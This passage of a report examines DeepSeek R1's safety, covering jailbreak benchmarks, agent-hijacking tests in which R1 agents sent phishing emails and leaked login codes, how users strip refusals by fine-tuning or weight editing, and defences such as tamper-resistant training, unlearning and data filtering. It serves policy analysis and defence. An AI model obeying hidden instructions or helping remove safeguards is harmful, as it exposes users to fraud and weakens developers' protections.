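Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran the best-known outside test less than two weeks after R1's release. They drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. The program succeeded with all 50. The researchers checked the results automatically and with human oversight, and the whole assessment cost less than $50.

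Fortune (2025) correctly reported that R1 had failed every test, but this does not mean that R1 answers any harmful question. The researchers measured how many requests had at least one successful jailbreak, which is much easier for an attacker to achieve than getting an answer at the first attempt. In the tests without jailbreaks, R1 declined or answered safely in a large share of cases.

Another model did almost as badly as R1. OpenAI's o1 had a failure rate of 26%, and the remaining models ranged from 36% to 96%, according to SecurityWeek. Gizmodo gives the 96% as the result for Meta's Llama 3.1. On 50 requests that is 48 failures, two fewer than R1. The test supports the conclusion that R1 was very easy to jailbreak, but the sample is too small to show that it was easier to jailbreak than Llama 3.1.

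Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's inexpensive training methods may have damaged R1's safety. Its test could not establish this because it did not compare versions of R1 trained in different ways. Cisco also sells protection for AI systems and recommended in the post that companies buy such products, which is a reason to read its interpretation with some care. The test result, however, is in line with DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9%.

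In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, tested R1, R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3.1 against four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, which implies that the original R1 was no better.

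CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a website. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those using the American frontier models. In simulations, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

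Hijacking differs from the misuse that most of the other tests cover because the victim is the person using the model, so an honest company that downloads R1 to sort its email has good reason to add protections. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller gap in a related test of 251 cases, in which hidden or conflicting instructions succeeded 40.2% of the time against R1, 34.3% against V3 and 15.5% against OpenAI's o3-mini.

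The CAISI evaluation had a political setting. NIST's announcement quotes the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". The announcement also gives percentages without the number of requests behind them, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI itself warned of known "methodological limitations" in its measurements. Even so, the difference between 94% and 8% is too large for small flaws in the method to explain.

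### Why the results differ

Researchers have reported harmful-answer rates for R1 from under 10% to 100%, and the rates vary widely even on the same benchmark. On HarmBench, DeepSeek's own figures imply that 65% of responses from R1's weights were unsafe. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports 30% for direct requests, and Cisco reports 100%.

The prompts account for part of this. HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and DeepSeek found that R1 did badly on them because it would write out the lyrics of well-known songs. A single HarmBench score does not separate these failures from help with weapons, though someone worried about weapons should care little about song lyrics. The six categories in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* do not include copyright. Cisco used a jailbreak for every request.

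R1's measured safety also depends on whether its reasoning is judged along with its final answer. When DeepSeek counted only the final answer, the unsafe rate on HarmBench fell from 65% to 42%. Zhou and colleagues found that the final answers were safer than the reasoning on every set they checked. In the code-execution tasks, 49.6% of R1's final answers were safe, but only 38.9% of its reasoning was. In some cases R1 worked through useful details of an attack in its reasoning and then refused to help. DeepSeek's safety reward covered the reasoning too, so the training did not fully achieve its purpose. A company that hosts R1 can hide the reasoning from its customers, but people who run the weights themselves can read all of it.

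Nearly all of these studies used another model as the judge, and different judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same response. DeepSeek found HarmBench's usual judge, a fairly small model, unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* used Llama-Guard.

Confusion about R1's safety comes mostly from which model was tested. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) used a distilled 70-billion-parameter model under the name "DeepSeek-R1", because the full R1 was too large for the researchers' computer. The distilled model is a version of Meta's Llama that never went through R1's safety training. It gave 151 unsafe answers to 1,260 unsafe prompts (12.0%), while OpenAI's o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%). The researchers ran the distilled model locally with no filter and accessed o3-mini through OpenAI's API.

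OpenAI's API blocked 565 of the 1,260 prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted these as safe. They acknowledge that they were in effect testing OpenAI's whole system. The results don't show how o3-mini would have answered the blocked prompts by itself. The study is therefore reasonable evidence of what ordinary users of the two products would encounter, but weak evidence of which model had the better safety training, and it provides no direct evidence about the full R1.

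Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing the distilled model against Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek started from. The share of safe answers fell from 52.9% for Llama to 46.0% for the distilled model on AirBench, and from 70.4% to 43.2% in the code-execution tasks. DeepSeek had weakened some of Meta's safety training, apparently unintentionally, by fine-tuning the model on reasoning examples. However, the distilled model resisted jailbreaks slightly better than Llama did.

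The CAISI comparison has a milder form of the same problem. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the companies' APIs. That is possible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, whose weights are public. But GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so CAISI almost certainly had to access them through a provider's service, where filters may have stopped some requests. The 8% may therefore partly reflect protection outside the American models' weights.

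### Which weaknesses belong to R1

Publishing a model's weights does not make the model more willing to help with harmful requests. DeepSeek chose how much safety training to give R1 before release, and other open-weight developers have chosen differently. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Google's small open-weight model Gemma-2-9B gave a harmful answer to one of the 200 direct requests, while R1 did so for 60. The researchers were not surprised by R1's result because they considered its safety training limited.

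A model can reason well without being weak at refusing harmful requests. The *FlagEval Findings Report* includes Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a much smaller open-weight reasoning model from Microsoft. Its harmful-answer score was 7.5% on direct requests and 2.1% with jailbreaks, compared with 30.0% and 39.6% for R1-0528. Its results suggest that DeepSeek could have made R1 safer, though the cause of R1's weakness remains uncertain because nobody has trained two versions of R1 that differ only in the amount of safety training.

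DeepSeek's report gives another explanation for the jailbreak results, which is that open models, including Qwen, are weak because they lack a risk control system when people run them locally. The report's own figures fit this poorly, since Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of jailbroken questions, slightly fewer than GPT-4o. If DeepSeek ran Qwen without a filter, as its explanation implies, then R1's rate of 85.9% is due more to its training than to its release as an open model.

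The form of release matters most when a developer relies heavily on a filter, as DeepSeek did, because a private copy of the model is then much less safe than the developer's own service. The gap is smaller when more of the protection is in the weights, but that protection lasts only until someone alters them.

A model's refusal of direct requests also gives little assurance that it will resist jailbreaks. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, jailbreaks raised Gemma's harmful-answer rate from 0.5% to 73.0%, about level with R1's 72.5%. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco study, found a related problem with leading closed models, which ranked differently when tested with single prompts than with longer conversations. The researchers conclude that single-prompt tests may be an insufficient basis for safety decisions.

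Newer Chinese open-weight models have improved in some respects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, may resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, although it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request in *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation by the research organisation FAR.AI that covered weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three kinds of attack then succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

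## How users change or remove a released model's safety training

A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so a user has to find wording that works and use it every time. A person who holds the weights can change the model so that it refuses less, or refuses different things. The change applies to every later prompt, and anyone can copy the altered model as easily as the original. With R1, changing the weights mostly adds convenience, since jailbreaks already worked on it often. Changing them matters more with a model that resists jailbreaks well, because further training can undo that resistance too.

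The argument that a developer cannot prevent this has four premises:

1. A model learns to refuse separately from learning the knowledge that its refusals guard.
2. Whoever holds the weights can change any of them.
3. Undoing refusals costs far less than training the model.
4. Nobody else can see the change or stop it.

If all four hold, the refusals in a published model restrain only people who choose to leave them in place.

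### Whether refusal is separate from knowledge

Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training, and they add that this knowledge is hard to remove once learned. Models mostly learn to refuse requests later. DeepSeek used its safety reward only near the end of R1's training, after the model had already learned chemistry and programming. The reward was meant to favour safe responses, not to make the model forget what it had learned.

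R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model and most of their knowledge, but they refuse different things. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of political censorship in R1, tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor and reports that V3 censored 1,344 of them, or 13.4%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the researchers chose the prompts for their effect on R1. Prompts that V3 censors might have made R1 look more open.

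In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin points out that safety training changes the same weights that encode a model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter. The model was not neutral before this training either, because pre-training already reflects the norms and gaps of its data. Lin cites R1's political censorship as an example, calling it a "substantial but partly editable component" of what the model learned.

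Lin is right about the weights, so removing refusals can have side effects. But the first premise holds if someone can change the refusals a great deal while changing the model's abilities only a little, even if refusal and knowledge share weights.

Further training can usually remove a model's refusals because refusing is much simpler to learn than the subject of the question. When R1 begins a response, it might assign 95% probability to words that open a refusal and 5% to words that open an answer. Further training can reverse those numbers without teaching the model anything about the subject, because the weights already contain what it needs to complete the answer. Teaching it chemistry it had never learned would take far more examples and far larger changes to the weights.

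Users can weaken many of a model's refusals with a single direct edit to its weights, because refusals on very different subjects partly depend on the same internal patterns. Most of the calculations behind mathematics or translation do not depend on those patterns, so the edit leaves them largely unchanged.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning for harmless purposes, compression and merging two models among the changes that can impair a model's safety. The distilled version of Meta's Llama 3.3 had lower safety scores than the original, which suggests that DeepSeek's distillation had this effect. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service should therefore retest the model's refusals.

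The first premise is false if the model never learned the dangerous material, because removing its refusals then exposes much less. Developers can try to keep the model from learning it by filtering the training data, one of the defences covered in the next section.

### Whether anyone with the weights can change them

Users can change R1's safety behaviour without knowing what each of its 671 billion weights does. They supply training examples, and gradient descent calculates from them which weights to change.

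Bengio and colleagues are concerned about highly motivated attackers, but note that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. The skill required has fallen quickly. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, Noam Schwartz says the work used to require a senior data scientist and can now be done on a $400 laptop. Schwartz runs Alice, a company that sells AI safety testing, and a laptop like that could handle only small models. But the Financial Times also removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using freely available software and no specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

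Automation has also increased the number of people altering models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks altered models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026. Before one automated program appeared in late 2025, people published about 89 newly altered models a month. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. People who only want to use an altered model need even less skill, because they can download one.

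Some developers try to make refusals harder to remove, but *TamperBench* (2026), which evaluated 21 open-weight models, found that current defences largely fail under systematic testing.

Closed models have the same weakness when their providers let customers fine-tune them. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that the safeguards of R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were easy to remove. Only the providers of the three closed models could respond by restricting or ending their fine-tuning services.

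### What it costs, and the hardware R1 needs

Casper and colleagues write that even when a model resists thousands of steps of further training, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Fifty dollars is about one hundred-thousandth of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reports as the cost of training V3. The estimate is general, though, and R1 is far larger than most models that people alter.

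R1's size is the best objection to the third premise, because even running the full model takes expensive equipment. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the smallest practical GPU server at about $350,000, with eight Nvidia H100s running a compressed copy of about 400 GB. *Beyond Release* (2025) prices Nvidia's larger H200 at about $32,000, so the eight needed for the uncompressed model would cost about $256,000, not counting the rest of the server. Newer chips reduce the number of GPUs needed, and *DeepSeek-R1*, an installation guide on the vLLM site, lists four Nvidia B200s as enough for a compressed version.

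Retraining takes more memory than running, because the computer must also store the calculated changes and other working values for each weight. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters for training every weight, compared with about 2 GB for running a model in a common 16-bit format. For R1 this comes to:

671 × 16 GB ≈ 10,700 GB

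By a rough rule, retraining all of R1's weights would fill the memory of 77 H200 GPUs, which would take ten servers with eight GPUs each. *Beyond Release* gives a lower figure of 3,250 GB for retraining a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, or about 8 GB per billion. At that rate, R1 would need about 5,400 GB and five servers. Methods that train only a small number of weights need less.

Few individuals could buy five or ten such servers, but an organisation could rent them. If each GPU cost $4 an hour, twice the rent that DeepSeek assumed for its older H800s, the eighty GPUs in ten servers would cost $7,680 a day. A week would cost about $54,000, or about 1% of the figure for training V3. The organisation would also need engineers who can train a model across many machines, and they are harder to find than the hardware.

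Small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, make up 41% of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found. Hardware limits who can retrain the full R1, but this offers little lasting protection, because one well-equipped organisation can retrain it and publish the result. Everyone else then needs only enough hardware to run it, or an account with a company that hosts it. NVIDIA reports that a server with eight H200s can run the full R1 at up to 3,872 tokens a second, which is enough for about 190 users at 20 tokens a second each.

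Users can remove R1's refusals at low cost, but to add an ability it lacks, they would have to find good training examples and might need much more computing power. Even then, the attempt could fail.

### What other people can see and stop

A developer is not notified when someone alters a model on a private computer, but researchers can count the altered models that people publish. Several have done so on Hugging Face, and their totals differ because they counted different things.

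WXXI News reports figures for models altered by one popular kind of weight editing. The Irish Times reports a count that the developer of one automated program gave the Financial Times. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a 2025 study of altered models and their use in cybercrime, searched more than 700,000 language models.

| Source | What it counts | Date or period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | Models altered by one kind of editing | 2024 | about 600 |
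| WXXI News | Models altered by one kind of editing | May 2026 | over 6,000 |
| The Irish Times | Models made with one program | Late 2025 to May 2026 | over 3,500 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Models altered by any method | Up to March 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Newly altered models, without copies | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Altered models, copies and related datasets | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 |

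These numbers overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The last one is large mainly because it includes 8,164 compressed copies of other altered models. The growth is still clear, with a tenfold rise in the first pair of figures. Altered models remain a small part of the whole. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 11,598, less than 2% of the language models it searched.

The program's developer also told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models made with it 13 million times, or about 3,700 times per model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found a higher average of 15,461 downloads for the models in its set. The developer has an interest in a large total, and neither figure shows how many people used the models.

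How people use altered models is mostly unknown. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an altered model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious because their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve good or bad purposes. The people NPR interviewed describe legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The program's developer considers AI models tools like any other and objects to a few companies deciding which answers are acceptable. That view has some force for political or sexual subjects, where reasonable people disagree about what a model should refuse, but less for instructions that could help someone kill many people.

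Companies that host models can act against the public copies. Hugging Face had marked 1,916 of the 11,598 models (16.5%) as unsuitable for some audiences when the researchers checked. It could also focus on a few accounts, since three had published 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. One of those accounts has since disappeared from the site, along with its models.

10a Labs doubts that such removals achieve much, because people repackage each altered model 2.4 times on average and store the copies under other accounts and on other sites. But its figures also suggest that people use altered models more when they are easier to install. New applications using altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up months before automation increased the supply of altered models, while another hosting service was making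 them easier to install. If easier installation did contribute, making it harder should reduce use somewhat.

The fourth premise therefore holds for a determined person working in private, but it is too strong for the public distribution of altered models, because hosting companies can see much of that distribution and make it less convenient. This report covers those companies' legal obligations with the other rules on released models.

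Google told the Financial Times that the removal of safeguards by editing a model's weights was a known technical challenge for all open models, and that it tests its own models before release. Meta declined to comment.

### Three companies that retrained R1

Fine-tuning is a normal way to adapt an open-weight model to a language, a profession or a company's needs, and most people who alter these models are not trying to make them dangerous. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning was the most common kind of alteration among models downloaded from Hugging Face, accounting for 21% of downloads. Large organisations have also retrained the full-size R1 several times, for different purposes.

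Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted R1 to answer questions on subjects censored in China. The original model often refused to answer them or gave the Chinese government's position. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 such subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages that had triggered censored responses. It then trained R1 on factual answers, but did not disclose exactly where those answers came from.

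In the description published with R1 1776, its retrained version of R1, Perplexity reports that people and judge models checked the model on more than 1,000 examples and that its mathematics and reasoning remained on a par with R1's. Others have since altered R1 1776, and its Hugging Face page lists 11 fine-tuned versions and 12 compressed ones.

Microsoft trained R1 further to reduce both political refusals and harmful content. It used about 350,000 examples on subjects where the model was reportedly biased and 110,000 on safety and refusal. On 3,300 prompts about blocked subjects in 11 languages, the new model answered 99.3%, the same share as Perplexity's R1 1776. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* also reports that the new model produced less harmful content than R1 or R1 1776 on 320 HarmBench requests. Further training can therefore reduce one kind of refusal and strengthen another in the same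 model.

Microsoft's comparison also supports Lin's warning about side effects. Perplexity had found no loss of reasoning ability, but Microsoft found that R1 1776 did significantly worse on a set of mathematics problems in Chinese. Both companies were evaluating their own products, and Microsoft had a reason to look for faults in a competing version. Still, a change aimed at political answers may well have affected the model's mathematics in Chinese, the language of many of those answers.

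Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 to censor political content more strictly. Chinese regulators require public AI models to reflect "socialist values", and in September 2025 the two presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which they had trained on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring* reports that Huawei claimed nearly 100% success in blocking toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal acts, with a performance loss below 1%. The success rate fell to 40% when users disguised their requests, for example through role-play or coded text.

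DeepSeek apparently had no part in the project. According to Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, Huawei and the university also published their version openly on several sites. Anyone who dislikes the added restrictions can download it and try to train them away.

Perplexity described refusals to answer political questions as censorship to remove, while Huawei counted them as part of safety. Further training can remove or reinforce these refusals, and DeepSeek's licence allows both. Because DeepSeek published the weights, each organisation able to retrain the model now makes that choice instead of DeepSeek. This benefits users who do not want the Chinese government's view of history, but it also lets people retrain the model to help with cyberattacks.

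### What "the safety of R1" can mean

Test results for the R1 weights that DeepSeek published in January 2025 also apply to exact copies. They do not apply to R1 1776, Microsoft's version or DeepSeek-R1-Safe, even though all three began as R1 and kept its size and most of its abilities. A claim such as "R1 is unsafe" or "R1 censors political questions" is therefore incomplete without the version's name.

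The model version is only part of what a user encounters, and Lin recommends evaluating the whole system in use, including its instructions, tools and filters. A hospital choosing a service based on R1 would need to know which weights the provider runs, whether anyone has compressed or retrained them, and which filters the provider uses. The hospital could not learn this from DeepSeek's published refusal rates.

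Copies of uncertain origin are also risky because, as Casper and colleagues warn, anyone who handles a model can introduce harmful behaviour. This includes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular input. When many people have handled a model, it is also harder to decide who is responsible for what it does. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 7% of Hugging Face downloads to models altered two or more times, so this is a practical concern for ordinary users.

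For a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, what the model can do after someone removes its refusals matters more than how often the original model refuses. Two models that refuse equally often may pose very different dangers if only one has learned how to make a pathogen more transmissible.

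## Whether safeguards can be made to survive tampering

Since people can remove a model's refusals, its developer can try to make them harder to remove, or try to keep very dangerous knowledge out of the model. Researchers have had more success keeping such knowledge out, though so far mostly in biology and with small models.

### What tamper resistance measures

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity so that its safeguards no longer work. Tamper resistance is how much data, computation and skill someone who holds the weights needs to do this. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only make tampering harder. Even this has a limit, because nobody would spend more to tamper with a model than to train a similar one from scratch. For R1 that limit is a little under $5.9 million, going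 by DeepSeek's figures for the final training runs.

A claim about tamper resistance means little unless it describes the attacker. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a formal definition in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They first fix a class of attackers, who have their own data on a forbidden subject and choose their own training method. If θ′ stands for the weights after an attack, the attack succeeds when two conditions both hold:

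F(θ′) > ε_F and R(θ′) > ε_R

F is the model's average score on the forbidden subject and R is its average score on ordinary tasks. The defender chooses the thresholds ε_F and ε_R, say 40% and 50%. An attack that raises the forbidden score to 45% but leaves the ordinary score at 20% would then not count as a success. Li and colleagues exclude such cases because the damaged model may only be repeating the attacker's data, without using anything the developer left in it. The defence holds if no attacker in the class succeeds and the released model has kept nearly all its ordinary ability. A defence that holds against attackers with 1,000 documents could therefore fail against attackers with 100,000.

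Refusal rates and jailbreak tests don't measure tamper resistance, because they leave the model's weights unchanged. A model could refuse every harmful request and resist every known jailbreak, yet still lose its refusals after a short fine-tuning run, because ordinary safety training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A model with no refusal training can be very tamper-resistant if it never learned the subject. It will try to answer but get the answer wrong.

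Most researchers measure tamper resistance by how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. Each step processes a batch of examples and updates the weights once. This unit is rough because batch sizes may differ many times over between researchers. Researchers can also count tokens, computation or effort. Casper and colleagues note that no standard test yet covers the full range of attacks.

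### Training against simulated attacks

In tamper-resistant training, the developer rehearses what an attacker might do. A well-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Each round has four steps:

1. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on harmful examples, as an attacker would.
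2. It measures how strongly the altered copy prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. It works out how to change the original model so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. It makes that change while penalising any loss of ability on harmless text.

The quantity that training tries to make small is:

L(θ) = E_a[H(a(θ))] + λ · K(θ)

Here θ is the model's current weights, a is one simulated attack, and a(θ) is the weights after that attack. H is the harmfulness measured in step 2, and E_a is its average over a collection of attacks. Ordinary safety training would use H(θ), the harmfulness before any attack.

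K measures damage to the model's other abilities. It rises when the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or when its internal activity on that text moves away from the original model's. λ is the weight given to K. A high λ protects those abilities but leaves less freedom to make changes that resist attack.

The protection depends heavily on which attacks the developer simulates. Kuo and colleagues trained models with TAR for 750 rounds, each simulating 4 to 16 fine-tuning steps, whereas a real attacker can run thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues point out that each existing method trains against a narrow class of attacks. Simulating attacks also takes a lot of computation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) left TAR out of its comparison partly for this reason, and partly because earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated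 abilities.

In a related method called SEAM, the developer trains the model so that any update that makes harmful answers more likely should also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. An attacker who keeps training it to give harmful answers should eventually break it.

Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM on open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Before any attack, the protected models gave harmful answers to less than 10% of requests in nearly every test. Simple attacks without fine-tuning raised the rate to between 16% and 96%, and TAR generally resisted them better than SEAM. Kuo and colleagues attribute the failures to harmful knowledge that the models acquired in pre-training and neither method removed. They also propose an extra training stage, which cut the attacks' success rates by 10% to 20%.

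Other defences have a similar record. According to Casper and colleagues, designers often report that their defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last several hundred steps. The UK AI Security Institute writes that dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods. *TamperBench* found the same general weakness across 21 models. Designers probably report better results because they test a defence against the attacks they had in mind, and even a small change in an attacker's settings can matter a great deal.

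### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. The developer collects a forget set of material that the model should lose and a retain set of material that it should keep. Li and colleagues write the general objective in this form:

L(θ) = S(θ; forget set) + λ · K(θ; retain set)

S is large when the model still gives the unwanted answers, and K is large when its ordinary behaviour has worsened. Some methods run the usual training in reverse on the forget set, which makes the correct next token less probable. Others scramble the model's internal activity when the subject comes up.

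This formula measures only the model as released, without simulating an attack, and a model can do badly on a subject while remaining easy to teach. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with facts about 20 authors that they had kept out of a small Qwen model's fine-tuning. They applied four unlearning methods using some of the facts about each author, then fine-tuned the resulting models on other facts about the same authors. The score for how much of this information the researchers could extract rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with a method called NPO, and from 0.032 to 0.257 with another called RMU.

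Their explanation concerns the gradient, the calculation that determines how each training step changes the weights. For one small step of size η, they prove that the forbidden score can rise by at most about

η · C · ‖g‖

where g is the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the forbidden subject, ‖g‖ is its size, and C limits how fast the score can change as the weights move. Unlearning lowers the score at the time of release, but nothing in its objective makes g smaller.

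Li and colleagues propose gradient sealing, which tries to shrink the gradient. Many units inside a language model pass their input through a function that is nearly flat when the input is very negative. The gradient there is close to zero, so training can barely change the weights that feed the unit. The developer trains a disposable copy of the model on some forbidden material, sees which units respond most, and adjusts the real model so that those units fall in the flat region whenever the forbidden subject comes up.

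In the researchers' own tests, this method resisted later fine-tuning better than older unlearning methods did. But a preliminary experiment suggests it will not block everything. When the researchers stopped updates from passing through the most responsive 10% of units, the model still learned about three quarters of what it otherwise would have. Given how earlier defences fared in outside tests, developers should not rely on this one until other groups have attacked it.

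Some researchers would rather teach a model false information about a dangerous procedure than leave a gap in its knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that these false beliefs do not yet generalise reliably to new contexts and can disturb the model's other beliefs.

Developers would like unlearning to work because they could apply it to a model they have already trained. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, still lists effective unlearning as something to develop. It describes filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

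### Filtering the training data

The best evidence for data filtering comes from a study by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford (O'Brien et al., first published in August 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and amount of training, but differed in what the researchers had removed from the text.

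The researchers tried to remove knowledge that was related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, rather than real instructions for weapons. They used a public collection of biology texts on these subjects and a matching set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP-Bio. A model that does badly on these questions probably lacks more dangerous knowledge too, but the test does not measure that directly.

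A language model drew a list of keywords from 24,453 documents in the collection. The filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. The strict version removed everything flagged. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens of training and cleared nearly half of them. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so both versions also discarded many harmless documents.

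Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs and used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. At the same rate, filtering the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3 would take roughly 77,500 GPU hours. At the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed, that would cost about $155,000, compared with $5.6 million for training the model. The expense is modest if a developer filters before training, but filtering afterwards would mean paying for the whole training run again.

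The filtered models scored at about chance on WMDP-Bio when they had to complete an answer without seeing the four options. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, language and everyday reasoning.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of biology that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the tested defences added after training could withstand. Those defences were versions of circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

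Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, but the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change. A company that adapts a filtered model for customer service is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

Filtering did worse in one tampering test. When the researchers manipulated the models' internal activity during multiple-choice questions, the filtered models answered surprisingly well. The same attack failed when the models had to complete the answers themselves, so the researchers suspect it had taught the models a general trick for choosing among options.

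The filter was also well matched to the attack, because the researchers took its keywords from the same collection they later used to attack the models. A developer filtering for real threats might not have this advantage and would have to anticipate what material an attacker might collect.

### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. With help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but easy with a summary of a relevant scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the information, even when the answer was in the prompt, and a filtered model with circuit breaking resisted attacks better than a model with either defence alone. But no combination of defences resisted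 an attack in which the researchers fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summary.

This weakness has become more serious as people connect models to web search. A filtered model could look up a paper it had never seen and explain it to the user. How much this would help an attacker is uncertain. Human experts are better than novices at finding and judging technical sources, and models that know a subject may have the same advantage. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. If it is true, a filtered model with a search engine would still be a poorer assistant than an unfiltered one. The missing information also has to be available somewhere, which is less likely for practical laboratory know-how than for published facts.

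### What filtering can and cannot remove

Filtering training data seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to tamper with than models trained on unfiltered text. This is probably because a scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, whereas a model can learn to insult someone, or to comply with a harmful request, from almost any text about people.

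Results also vary among attempts to filter technical knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute says that Anthropic, like O'Brien and colleagues, reduced harmful ability without losing useful ability. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. They cannot say exactly why, because developers often do not publish how much text they removed or how much computing they used to find it.

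Filtering training data may be less effective for larger models. They learn more from each example, so a few documents that the filter missed could be enough to teach them what it was meant to remove. They may also infer some of the missing information from harmless material. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size of model, roughly a hundredth the size of R1, so their results cannot show whether filtering works less well on larger models.

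### How much protection 10,000 steps gives

Stephen Casper, who co-led the study, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious and acknowledges that 10,000 training steps is not very many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, software and skill to run thousands more.

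A rough calculation supports the paper's caution. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the longest attack in the study needed:

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

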